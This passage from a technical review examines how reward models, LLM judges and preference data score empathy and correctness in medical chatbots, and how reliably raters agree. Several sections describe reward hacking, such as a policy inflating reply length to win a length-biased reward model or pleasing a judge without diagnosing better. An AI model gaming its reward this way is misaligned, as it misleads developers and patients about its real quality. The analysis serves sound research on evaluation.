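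Even with separate heads, the two scores may not be independent. If a warm opening made clinicians more lenient about correctness, the correctness head will learn that bias. A large set of empathy labels may also push the shared layers towards features of tone and away from medical content. The four-version warfarin grid gives a quick check. Changing the opening should barely change the correctness score, and swapping the sentence about ibuprofen should barely change the empathy score.

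### Separate reward models

Before developers applied RLHF to medical chatbots, they were already using models that scored only empathy. PARTNER, which the team behind EPITOME published in 2021, rewrote peer supporters' messages to make them more empathetic. Its reward included the increase in empathy, as scored by classifiers trained on EPITOME labels, and measures of fluency and coherence. It had no reward for medical accuracy, which mattered less for supportive messages than it would for advice about drugs such as warfarin.

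QuarkMed, a medical model that Alibaba offers to the public in China, uses several reward models at once. In *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe one for honesty, meaning medical accuracy, one for helpfulness, and one that checks that the final answer agrees with the model's reasoning. For style and format, they use a language model with written principles because they can add a rule to its prompt without collecting new labels.

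The honesty and helpfulness models needed very different amounts of expert work. For helpfulness, the team took tens of thousands of questions from its logs, had several models answer them and asked annotators which answers they preferred. The team found this fairly straightforward because the criteria match people's intuitions. During reinforcement learning, the team also labelled new replies from the policy, because the policy could otherwise raise its score by writing longer answers.

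Factual errors are expensive to find by hand, so the team built a loop for honesty:

1. They trained a language model to reason through a reply and then give it a score, using examples that people had checked.
2. That model scored several candidate replies to each question, and the team turned the scores into preference pairs.
3. They filtered these pairs, added pairs that people had labelled, and fitted a reward model to the combined set with the Bradley–Terry loss.
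4. The reward model scored new replies. Where its scores were wrong or ambiguous, the replies went back to human annotators for new labels, which improved both models.

The loop sends experts the replies that the reward model scores with low confidence, so its weak point is errors that both models miss with high confidence. The two models are likely to miss some of the same errors because the reward model learns partly from the first model's pairs. Clinicians would catch some of these errors by checking a random sample of high-scoring replies.

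Li, Yan and colleagues describe no reward for empathy, but their system suggests how a team could add one. Lay raters could label empathy about as easily as they label helpfulness, and the team could retrain the empathy model without changing the one for honesty. The drawback is the extra computation, because every reward model has to score every reply.

In *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions A Case Study in Clinical Reasoning*, Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce that cost. Their method, ALFA, trains a model to ask patients good follow-up questions. It divides a good question into six attributes. Clarity, focus and answerability apply to any conversation, while medical accuracy, diagnostic relevance and avoiding leading wording are specific to clinical work. Empathy isn't one of them, but the problem of merging several qualities is the same.

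The researchers collected follow-up questions from r/AskDocs and had a large Llama model rewrite them, each time to make the question better or worse on one attribute without changing the others. A language model then checked whether each rewrite had made the intended change, and the researchers discarded the 13.9% of pairs that failed. This left about 80,000 preference pairs, each labelled with the attribute that changed.

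The researchers compared merging the attributes at three stages: pooling all the pairs and training on them together, training six reward models and averaging their weights into one, or training six policies and averaging those. Averaging the reward models leaves only one reward model to run during PPO. They ruled out running all six and adding up their scores because it would take too much compute.

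In the next table, the win rate is how often a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's question to one from the same model without this training. Diagnostic accuracy comes from 302 simulated consultations, in which the model questions a patient and a separate module then chooses the answer.

| Training method | What the researchers merged | Model size (parameters) | Win rate | Diagnostic accuracy |
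|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Data | 3 billion | 68.6% | 85.0% |
| DPO | Policies | 3 billion | 65.0% | 87.8% |
| DPO | Data | 8 billion | 68.2% | 88.7% |
| DPO | Policies | 8 billion | 65.1% | 88.1% |
| PPO | Data | 3 billion | 97.3% | 84.8% |
| PPO | Reward models | 3 billion | 98.0% | 84.4% |
| PPO | Policies | 3 billion | 64.8% | 86.8% |

Merging reward models produced the questions that scored best with the judge, and medical experts also preferred them 86.3% of the time. But these questions led to slightly fewer correct diagnoses than merging policies did. The gap is about seven consultations out of 302, and in the larger model merging data led to two more correct diagnoses than merging policies. These results don't establish a best way to merge, but they show that a model can win almost every comparison on quality without diagnosing any better. Li, Mun and colleagues suggest that the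 simulation partly explains this. The patient records contain only what human questioners had drawn out, so a better question may have no answer there.

ALFA also provides a rare test of separate labels against a single one. The researchers repeated the procedure with rewrites that were "better" or "worse" overall. The resulting questions had similar win rates with the judge, around 66% for the single label and 65% for the six attributes. Diagnostic accuracy was higher with separate attributes, at 87.8% against 83.8% for the smaller model (a difference of 12 consultations) and 88.1% against 85.8% for the larger one (seven consultations). This is modest support for separate labels, and the win rates alone would not have shown it.

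The smaller model also did better when trained on both kinds of attribute than on either alone. It reached 81.8% with only the three general attributes, 86.1% with only the three clinical ones and 87.8% with all six.

### A language model with written criteria

An LLM judge needs no labelled pairs, so a team can begin training as soon as it has written a prompt. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DOCTOR-R1*, used one to train a model that interviews patients. The policy is Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Another Qwen3-8B plays the patient, and a third acts as the judge. After each turn, the judge writes out its reasoning and scores the policy's reply from −5 to 5 on eight dimensions:

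| Dimension | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety | 1.0 |
| Soundness of reasoning | 1.0 |
| Medical accuracy | 1.0 |
| Information gathering | 0.8 |
| Agreement with an expert reference | 0.7 |
| Completeness | 0.7 |
| Empathy and clarity | 0.5 |
| Humility | 0.5 |

The reward is the weighted total divided by 31, the highest total possible, so it runs from −1 to 1. Each extra point for accuracy adds 0.032 to the reward, and each extra point for empathy adds 0.016. A negative safety score vetoes the total and sets the reward to −1, whatever the other scores are. Otherwise, a negative score for reasoning or accuracy vetoes the total and sets the reward to −0.75. When the conversation ends, the judge also compares the final diagnosis with the known answer and gives 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is partly correct and 0 if it is wrong.

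One of their published failures shows why the veto matters. A patient with a slipped disc reported severe back pain that ibuprofen hadn't relieved. The policy suggested seeing a specialist about injections and asked about numbness and weakness in the legs. It didn't ask about bladder or bowel trouble, which can mean that the nerves at the base of the spine need emergency treatment. The judge gave the reply 4 for accuracy, 3 for reasoning and −3 for safety, and the veto set the reward to −1. Without the veto, the weighted total would have been about 0.30, and training would have treated a dangerous omission as a fairly good reply.

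Lai and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the reward removed. They tested each on 500 cases from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with scoring criteria.

| Reward used in training | Unsafe replies | Empathy (1–5) | HealthBench communication | HealthBench emergency referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.8% | 4.39 | 47.2 | 54.4 |
| No veto | 1.8% | 4.19 | 46.9 | 52.7 |
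| No weight on empathy or humility | 1.0% | 3.88 | 39.4 | 54.3 |
| No turn-by-turn reward | 1.8% | 3.82 | 39.1 | 52.2 |

Removing the weights on empathy and humility lowered the communication score by almost eight points and left emergency referrals nearly unchanged. Removing the veto more than doubled the rate of unsafe replies, although the increase was only from roughly four to nine in 500 cases. The figures for unsafe replies and empathy come from the evaluator that supplied the training reward, so they partly measure how well the policy learned to get high scores from it. The two HealthBench columns are better evidence because GPT-4.1 scored them instead.

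The judge's agreement with doctors is the weakest part of the system. Two physicians scored 40 cases, and Lai and colleagues report a rank correlation with the judge of just over 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. They call the ranking of models consistent, but their scores for medical accuracy show otherwise:

| Model | Judge's accuracy score | Physicians' accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
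| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 3.78 |
| Doctor-R1 | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 3.43 | 4.50 |
| UltraMedical-8B | 3.00 | 3.63 |

The judge and the physicians ranked the top three models in opposite orders. With so few cases this may be chance, but it gives little reason to trust the dimension that triggers the veto. The physicians didn't score empathy, so the comparison doesn't test whether the judge can recognise it. The empathy criterion is also loose. It rewards "simple and reassuring language", so a reply can earn points for being easy to read, or for reassurance that nobody has checked.

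None of Doctor-R1, QuarkMed, ALFA and Zhongjing reports figures for a critic trained on separate human labels of factual correctness and empathy. Zhongjing's annotators gave one combined ranking, QuarkMed's labels cover honesty and helpfulness, ALFA's pairs come from a language model, and Doctor-R1's judge relies on a prompt.

### How much detail the written criteria need

If a prompt replaces the human labels, its wording has to convey the standards that raters would otherwise learn in training. *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback* (Redgate, Bean and Mahdi, 2024) tested how much the wording of a constitution matters. A constitution is a set of written guidelines that a language model follows when it comments on another model's work. In the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a doctor, a patient and a reviewer. After one consultation, the reviewer gave the doctor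 up to 100 words of feedback, and the doctor then held a second consultation with the same patient.

The researchers gave the reviewer one of four constitutions. The longest described best practice in patient-centred communication under six headings, with specific roles and skills for each. A second contained EPITOME's three items. A third said only that the reviewer was giving feedback to a doctor, and the last gave no guidelines. They then recruited 215 people online to compare the second consultations, asking one question for each of the six headings and one about overall preference.

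| Skill | Result for the best-practice constitution |
|---|---|
| Building the relationship | Preferred to the others |
| Involving the patient in decisions | Preferred to the others |
| Responding to emotions | Preferred to the others |
| Gathering information | No clear difference |
| Providing information | No clear difference |
| Making sure the patient knows what to do next | Worse than the doctor-only constitution and than no guidelines |

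The EPITOME constitution helped only with responding to emotions. The instruction to review a doctor had no detectable effect. No constitution did better on the practical skills than giving the reviewer no guidelines.

Redgate and colleagues suggest that a model can imitate sensitivity by adding suitable phrases, whereas managing an exchange of information requires planning and a sense of what the patient knows. The 100-word limit may also have contributed, since a reviewer covering six headings has little room for each. The best-practice constitution had another advantage on the emotional skills, because the raters' questions came from the same framework.

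The study used only two conversations per constitution, so all 215 raters judged the same eight. The researchers also didn't train a model. They assumed that guidelines that improve a conversation through feedback would also improve a model trained on the results. Still, the pattern suggests a risk in using one long prompt for both qualities, because extra detail may improve bedside manner without making the instructions to the patient clearer. Many raters also said they disliked wordy or overly emotional replies, even ones they had marked as more empathetic.

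### Training on pairs without a critic

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a critic. In place of a reward score, it uses the change in a reply's probability since training began. If π is the probability that the policy gives to a reply, π₀ the probability that the starting model gives to it, y⁺ the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

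At the start of training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the policy becomes five times as likely as the starting model to write the preferred reply and half as likely to write the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.58 with β at 0.1. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

DPO takes less compute than PPO or GRPO because it doesn't generate and score new replies during training, but this means it gets no feedback on mistakes that appear only after the policy has changed. It also has the single-label problem, because each pair has only one winner. DPO produces no separate scores for correctness and empathy that a team could inspect.

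Li, Yan and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO for QuarkMed. They used reward models for both, and formed the DPO pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to each question. GRPO scored 3.84 out of 5 overall. DPO scored 3.49, below the 3.60 of DeepSeek-R1, a general model they used as a baseline. GRPO scored 2.40 out of 3 on honesty and DPO scored 2.16. DPO was ahead only on comprehensiveness.

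Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy by Design*, used DPO to make replies to family caregivers both more accurate and more empathetic. They started with 1,000 questions and answers based on published material about ageing and caregiving, much of it concerning Alzheimer's disease. For each question, a Llama model wrote one reply to prefer and one to reject, following these instructions:

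| | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Simple but accurate | Complex but accurate |
| Medication and supplements | Do not prescribe | Do prescribe |
| Tone | Friendly and sympathetic | Rude and cold |
| Length | 100 tokens | 200 tokens |

The researchers trained three open models on the pairs and tested them on 500 other questions. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for empathy and for correctness, which it judged by comparing the answer with a reference answer.

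| Model | Correctness before | Correctness after | Empathy before | Empathy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.730 | 0.782 | 0.696 | 0.725 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.522 | 0.720 | 0.522 | 0.720 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.706 | 0.755 | 0.707 | 0.756 |

Two other automatic measures of factual agreement also rose for all three models, and the text became easier to read. Umucu and colleagues conclude that preference training improved both accuracy and empathy.

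The DeepSeek model's correctness score equals its empathy score to three decimal places, both before and after training, and Mistral's two scores differ by only 0.001. Either the automatic judge barely distinguished the two qualities or someone made a copying error. The paper's text also gives Llama's empathy gain as 0.71 to 0.83, much larger than the gain in its table. No caregiver or clinician rated the answers.

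The pairs also give little reason to expect more accurate replies. The instructions ask for accurate terminology in both replies, so the pairs don't systematically match a true statement with a false one. The two replies differ in tone, length, vocabulary and whether they prescribe anything. A policy can lower the DPO loss by producing shorter, friendlier replies that name drugs less often, without learning anything new about dementia.

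The correctness scores may have risen for other reasons. A reply of 100 tokens makes fewer claims than one of 200, so it has fewer chances to contradict the reference answer. The training answers also drew on the same kind of sources as the test answers, so the policy may have picked up their usual content and phrasing. And some of the rejected replies probably contained bad advice, since the model had instructions to prescribe whether or not a prescription made sense. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to train on pairs with the same length and content but different tones, then see whether correctness still improves.

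The woman on warfarin needs to hear which painkillers to avoid and which one she could ask her pharmacist about, but a policy that has learned not to prescribe may leave this out because it has also learned to avoid naming medicines. Umucu and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that simple and reassuring language could reduce medical precision.

To teach facts, a dataset needs false replies that are as kind as the true ones. The two empathic replies in the warfarin grid make such a pair, because the policy can't lower the loss on them by changing its tone. The two correct replies make a pair that teaches empathy, for questions that call for it. ALFA's method of rewriting one attribute at a time could produce many pairs of both kinds, provided that clinicians check both the supposedly true sentences and the supposedly false ones.

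## How far scores for empathy can be trusted

How closely raters agree about empathy limits both what a critic can learn and what a test can show about it. The critic learns from people's ratings, and its developers then test it against more ratings of the same kind. If raters often disagree, some of those ratings are mistaken or arbitrary. The critic will partly learn these errors, and a critic that avoids them will still lose points in the test.

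### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of replies to which two raters give the same mark, but this can be high by chance. If each rater gives 0 to a random 90% of replies and 1 to the rest, they will still agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the raters' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected if each had given out the same number of each mark at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Weighted kappa also counts larger gaps between marks as greater disagreement. The quadratic version squares the gap, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

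Suppose two raters score 100 replies from 0 to 2 on one of EPITOME's items:

| | Rater B gives 0 | Rater B gives 1 | Rater B gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A gives 0** | 39 | 8 | 3 | 50 |
| **Rater A gives 1** | 8 | 16 | 6 | 30 |
| **Rater A gives 2** | 3 | 6 | 11 | 20 |
| **Total** | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The two raters give the same mark to 66 replies, differ by one point on 28 and by two points on 6. Weighting each disagreement by the square of the difference gives a total of 28 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 52. If the raters had used each mark just as often but at random, they would have differed by one point on about 42 replies and by two points on about 20, for a total of 42 × 1 + 20 × 4 = 122. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 52/122, or 0.57.

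Studies of empathy also use two related statistics, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC). Alpha has a similar scale to kappa but can handle more than two raters and missing scores. The ICC estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies, with 1 meaning all of it.

### What experts agree on

In the study that introduced Lend an Ear, Kumar and colleagues measured agreement among three communication experts, all co-authors. Each expert marked the same 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets. Each dataset had its own framework, with 21 items across the four. The median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58, about the same as in the example above, but kappa varied widely between items. The researchers also compared the experts' median mark with marks from crowdworkers and from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had three expert-scored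 examples in its prompt.

| Item | Experts with each other (median) | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Emotional reactions | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
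| Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| **Median of all 21 items** | **0.58** | **0.60** | **0.33** |

Explorations are easy to mark because they are usually questions, and a rater can see whether a reply contains one. To mark an interpretation, the rater has to decide what the person was feeling and whether the words show that the supporter understood it. In one conversation, the experts counted "Being alone is difficult" as a weak interpretation because it paraphrased the person's situation. A crowdworker gave the same reply full marks for a different sentence, in which the supporter mentioned reconnecting with an old friend. The experts also disagreed with each other about interpretations. One pair reached a kappa of 0.62, while the other two pairs reached only 0.26 and 0.29, so one expert was probably applying a different standard.

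This is a problem for medical critics because Randhawa and colleagues' scheme for health questions leaves out explorations, the only EPITOME item on which Kumar's experts agreed closely. More practice might have improved their agreement. They worked from brief instructions, whereas communication researchers usually train raters together until they reach a set level of agreement, so 0.58 is a cautious estimate of how closely experts can agree.

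Crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less. Even the EPITOME raters, who had practised beforehand, reached only 0.51 on explorations, and averaging several crowdworkers' marks did not bring them up to the experts' level. The study's discussion gives the median for crowdworkers as 0.20, but the item-by-item figures support 0.33.

The researchers compared Gemini with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's marks, so its score of 0.60 does not mean that it judged empathy better than the experts did. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) gives the same warning about its own results. Two experts marked 60 replies for how far each one soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed the user. The experts' kappas with each other were 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and only 0.40 for endorsement, which becomes sycophancy when the user is wrong. Two language models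 reached kappas between 0.63 and 0.72 against the experts' average.

Gemini also did worst at detecting when emotions were dismissed, which a medical critic should catch. Its kappa with the experts was 0.17, far below the experts' 0.49 with each other. A team that reported only the median of 0.60 would miss this.

The choice of statistic can hide even more. Many studies of language-model judges treat the experts' median as the right answer and report an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. To calculate F1 on a seven-point scale, they first have to split the scale into "low" and "high." Kumar and colleagues found that, with a convenient cut-off, all nine items in one framework had an F1 of 100%, although most of the kappas were between 0.4 and 0.6.

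### Disagreement among clinicians

Clinicians do not necessarily agree with each other more than communication experts do. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports that the experts who rated its models' replies agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. This appears to be a raw percentage, not corrected for chance. If the experts had sorted replies into acceptable and unacceptable, with half in each group, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74% agreement would be a kappa of 0.48.

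Agreement was much lower in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). Three psychiatrists scored 360 model-written replies about mental health on eight factors, using the same instructions and a calibrated rubric. The ICC ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum acceptable. The psychiatrists disagreed least about ADHD and most about suicide and self-harm, even though the safety rules there are clearer. They probably disagreed because they tolerated different levels of risk and had different views on how firmly a chatbot should direct someone.

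Some psychiatrists consistently marked higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and each could explain their marks with a coherent clinical philosophy. Averaging the three psychiatrists' marks would produce a score that matches none of their philosophies. A team has to decide which approach its chatbot should take, or keep the clinicians' labels separate.

Averaging several raters' scores helps when their disagreement is closer to random. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 8 to 10 experts rated each simulated counselling conversation in Japanese. On empathy and three other scales, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was only 0.20 to 0.26 for a single expert's scores and 0.79 to 0.84 for the panel's average. The panel range is a rough guide because different experts rated different simulated clients. The standard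 formula for averaging gives about 0.69 to 0.76 for nine raters.

Most teams couldn't pay nine experts to mark every training pair. They could use a panel for the few hundred replies in the test set, where errors do the most damage, and have one or two people mark each training pair. A model can still learn from a large training set that contains a fair number of random mistakes.

### The ceiling on a critic's score

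Suppose one reply in every pair is more empathetic, but raters pick the wrong one 20% of the time at random. A critic that is right 90% of the time will agree with the labels when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of pairs) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 2%), so its measured agreement is 74%.

| Critic picks the truly better reply | Agreement with labels that are 20% wrong | Agreement with labels that are 10% wrong |
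|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 66% |
| 80% | 68% | 74% |
| 90% | 74% | 82% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% |

When 20% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect critic scores only 80%. The errors also shrink the measured differences between critics, so a real improvement of ten points appears as six. If three raters judge each pair independently and the team uses the majority's choice, the share of wrong labels falls to about 10%.

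Two raters who are each wrong 20% of the time agree on only 68% of pairs, so the critic that is right 90% of the time agrees with a rater more often than another rater would. In this example the critic is more accurate than a single rater, but it is still wrong on one pair in ten, and the agreement figure alone does not show which pairs those are.

The 80% ceiling holds only when the raters' mistakes are random. If raters tend to favour longer replies, a critic can learn the same bias and agree with more than 80% of the labels by repeating their mistakes. Majority votes do not remove a bias that most raters share. A very high score can therefore be a reason to check whether something simple, such as length, predicts the labels.

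### Language models as judges

Language models are more consistent than people, which makes them attractive as judges, but a model can make the same mistake every time, and several models can share it. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), four models used the same rubric to score how chatbots handled suicide risk. The models' agreement with each other was 0.78, and each model's agreement with itself over five scorings of the same conversations was between 0.92 and 0.98. But when GPT-4o and the clinicians disagreed, it was most often because a clinician marked a reply as best practice and GPT-4o marked it as having high potential for harm.

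The models' explanations can show where their standards differ from the experts'. In the Japanese counselling study, experts criticised shallow reflection of the client's emotions, but the models often gave credit for respectful tone, coherent structure and quick planning even when the replies had little emotional depth.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) proposes checking separately whether a judge ranks replies in the same order as clinicians, whether its scores match theirs, and whether it is consistently more lenient. If clinicians give three replies 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the order is perfect but every score is a point too high. The extra point does no harm when a team uses the scores to train a policy, because training depends on differences between scores, but it matters if the team rejects every reply below a cut-off such as 3. Leniency that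 varies is worse, because if the judge adds a point only to long replies, the policy will learn to write long replies.

The study averages each chatbot's scores over many conversations before comparing the judge with the clinicians. This reduces noise when ranking chatbots, but it is less suited to testing a critic, because a critic has to score individual replies, where errors do not cancel out.

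Patients have rarely checked such judges. One exception is 3EM-Ranker, which *From Generation to Collaboration* used to compare replies for empathy. Three patients with prostate cancer compared physicians' replies with AI-written ones. The alignment score between their choices and the method's was 0.57 with Qwen3 as the judge and 0.55 with LLaMA3, compared with 0.23 for an earlier method. The improvement is encouraging, but three people with the same disease cannot represent patients in general.

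The researchers also had a model edit physicians' replies to make them more empathetic, and compared the edited replies with the originals on 14 general medical questions. LLaMA3 rated the edited reply more empathetic in 92.8% of cases and Qwen3 in 57.1%, though neither ever rated the original more empathetic. Using 3EM-Ranker as the only reward would be dangerous, because it ranked replies that a model had written from scratch as the most empathetic, and those replies contained fewer than 40% of the facts in the physicians' answers.

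### Evaluators trained to recognise empathy

A team can also train a small model on texts that already have empathy scores, instead of prompting a large one. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches, along with an older metric, SocioT Warmth, which calculates a warmth score from the probabilities that GPT-2, an early language model, assigns to a text.

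The researchers trained four evaluators on about 45,000 texts, including conversations and short essays. One assigns each reply to one of five empathy bands. The other three predict an empathy score directly, and two of these also learned to rank a more empathetic version of a reply above a less empathetic one.

To test the evaluators, the researchers had GPT-4o write an empathetic and an unempathetic reply to each question, with similar content and length. GPT-4o-mini added a short neutral reply. Some questions were about everyday life, and others had a known answer. In one everyday case, somebody had packed all their forks before eating a takeaway. Both longer replies suggested chopsticks or asking a neighbour, but the empathetic one opened by acknowledging the frustration and the unempathetic one by saying that these things happen to everyone. The researchers also weakened stock apologies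 and reassurances so that an evaluator could not succeed just by spotting familiar phrases.

People then rated individual replies from 1 to 5, with three to five ratings for each reply. Nobody rated two replies to the same question. Within each pair, the reply with the higher median rating counted as more empathetic, and the evaluators' task was to pick it.

Shi and colleagues tested the order of replies because people used the scale so differently. A generous rater might give two replies 4 and 5 where a strict one gives them 2 and 3, but both agree on which reply is better. Similarly, training one evaluator to rank replies lowered its correlation with existing empathy ratings from 0.82 to 0.69, but it ordered the pairs about as well as before.

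However, the test does not get the full benefit of relative judgements, because nobody rated both replies in a pair. A strict rater's score for one reply could be compared with a generous rater's score for the other. Taking the median of three to five ratings only partly corrects for this.

| Evaluator | Similar length, different empathy | Empathetic against short neutral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
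| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 99.7% | 79.7% |
| Trained: number, with ranking | 58.3% | 97.7% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 98.7% | 77.9% |
| Trained: number | 58.3% | 97.0% | 77.7% |
| Trained: five bands | 60.7% | 90.7% | 75.7% |
| Trained: number, with ranking and a narrower scale | 55.0% | 85.3% | 70.2% |
| SocioT Warmth | 50.7% | 11.7% | 31.2% |

The best evaluators average 78% to 80%, but they are nearly perfect on pairs that include a short neutral reply and not far above chance on pairs whose replies are similar in length. A rule that always chose the longer reply would get close to 100% on the first kind and about 50% on the second, for an average of about 75%, only a few points below the best evaluators. The evaluators may well have noticed that the short replies contained no sympathy, but their results on those pairs do not show whether they recognised empathy or just preferred longer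 text.

The short replies also explain most of SocioT Warmth's poor result, an average accuracy of 31%. On pairs of similar length it was no better than chance, but the best evaluator was only ten percentage points ahead. Against the short neutral replies it was wrong 88% of the time, probably because it tends to give short texts higher scores. Among eight examples that the researchers wrote by hand, "Just OK." scored 0.187, while a message that expressed sympathy and offered to listen scored 0.091, the lowest of the eight.

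The percentages are consistent with a test of about 300 pairs of each kind, which gives a margin of error of five or six points for the pairs of similar length, too wide to rank the better evaluators. They did much better on questions with a known answer, where the five-band evaluator reached 75%, than on everyday questions, where no evaluator got above 54.5%.

The labels may be part of the problem. If people can barely tell which of two similar replies is more empathetic, the order of the replies' median ratings is partly luck, and even an excellent evaluator would score badly. Researchers could test this by having a second group rate the same pairs and checking how often it produced the same order.

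### Echo-N1 and replies from an unfamiliar model

A critic also has to judge replies unlike those it learned from, because the policy's writing changes during training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echo-N1* with a critic for a companion chatbot, which people talk to for company. People want different kinds of comfort, so the critic first infers from the conversation what the user is likely to want. It then writes out its reasoning and decides whether the chatbot's reply is better than a reference reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote replies of varying quality for the training pairs, and the annotators who had supplied the conversations checked those replies.

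The familiar test set used conversations and labels from the same annotators as the training data. In the other set, the model Kimi-K2 wrote the replies.

| Critic | Familiar replies | Replies from Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Echo-N1's critic (32 billion parameters) | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| Echo-N1's critic (8 billion) | 83.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, without this training | 77.7% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 76.5% | 50.6% |
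| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a long prompt | 88.8% | 92.0% |
| WorldPM-72B, trained on the same pairs | 98.0% | 78.3% |

WorldPM is a conventional reward model that scores each reply separately. The other critics were shown both replies together and had to choose correctly twice, with the order swapped the second time. Guessing would succeed about 25% of the time for those critics and 50% of the time for WorldPM, so WorldPM's figures are not directly comparable with the rest.

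The larger Echo-N1 critic's training carried over in part to unfamiliar replies. Its accuracy fell 24 points on them, but Qwen3-32B, the model it started from, fell 21. Training added about 16 points on familiar replies and 12 on unfamiliar ones. Gemini's 92% accuracy on the unfamiliar pairs shows that they were clear enough to judge. However, Gemini needed a prompt thousands of tokens long, written with psychologists, and its accuracy fell sharply when the team shortened it. The long prompt made Gemini too slow and expensive to score every reply during training.

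WorldPM had the best result on familiar replies, but it was the worst critic to train against. Within a few steps, the chatbot's replies grew to the maximum length. The preferred replies in the training pairs were usually longer, and WorldPM had learned to reward length itself. Scoring each reply against a reference delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000, and replacing the continuous score with a win or loss also delayed it. Replies did not grow this way with Echo-N1's own critic, but that run also used a second critic that rewarded human-like style.

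The team saw a similar mismatch with the critics for human-like style. One version was given only the reply, and another was also given the conversation. The reply-only version did slightly better on the ordinary test (90.8% against 89.5%) and far better on deliberately difficult examples (90.6% against 31.3%). But training against it produced a chatbot that sounded natural and ignored logic. Only the version given the conversation was usable, so choosing a critic by these test scores would have led to the wrong choice.

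Zhang and colleagues also tested training that rewards only the outcome. Their full reward combined scores for sound reasoning and for reaching the right verdict. When they removed the reasoning score, the reward soon stopped rising and accuracy on held-out examples fell, a sign of overfitting. With the full reward, held-out accuracy kept improving. They call the model trained in this experiment the policy, but it seems to have been the critic rather than the chatbot, because they measured how well it picked the better reply.

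The finished chatbot successfully completed 14 of 30 simulated support conversations, and its starting model completed none. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged these conversations and had also written the reference replies used in training, so the result is not independent evidence that people would find the chatbot more empathetic. On the team's own test of memory and common sense, the score fell from 45.5 to 34.6. Supervised fine-tuning caused that drop, and reinforcement learning recovered some of it.

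### Are correctness scores more reliable?

Clinicians might be expected to agree more about correctness than about empathy, because they can check a claim about a drug against a guideline. The best direct comparison of agreement on the two is in the supplement to *Research through Evaluation (RtE) for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*. Clinicians rated replies to messages from patients with prostate cancer. The replies came from either the care team or a chatbot with access to the patients' records.

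| Raters | Agreement on correctness (alpha) | Agreement on empathy (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians who did not know who had written each reply | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| Three clinicians in a larger round | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Four language models | 0.10 | 0.17 |

In the smaller round, both clinicians rated the care team as more correct, but they disagreed about which source showed more empathy, even though they had the same written definition of it. One gave the care team 4.16 out of five for empathy and the chatbot 3.00, while the other gave the care team 4.53 and the chatbot 4.70.

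The larger round is harder to interpret. Its alphas are also higher for correctness than for empathy, but the ICC for a single rater was 0.17 for correctness and 0.22 for empathy, which suggests poor agreement on both. However, most of the marks were above 4, and an ICC tends to be low when the replies hardly differ. The table also includes an alpha of 0.81, although its note puts every alpha below 0.667. In an earlier round, two clinicians compared the replies side by side, and their alpha for correctness was only 0.30, so correctness labels are not reliable in every format.

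The language models had a bigger problem with correctness. The next table shows how much higher, on average, each rater scored the chatbot than the care team. A negative number means the care team scored higher.

| Rater | Correctness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −0.30 | +0.12 |
| GPT-4o | +0.17 | +0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.46 | +0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | +0.37 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4 | −0.15 | −0.82 |

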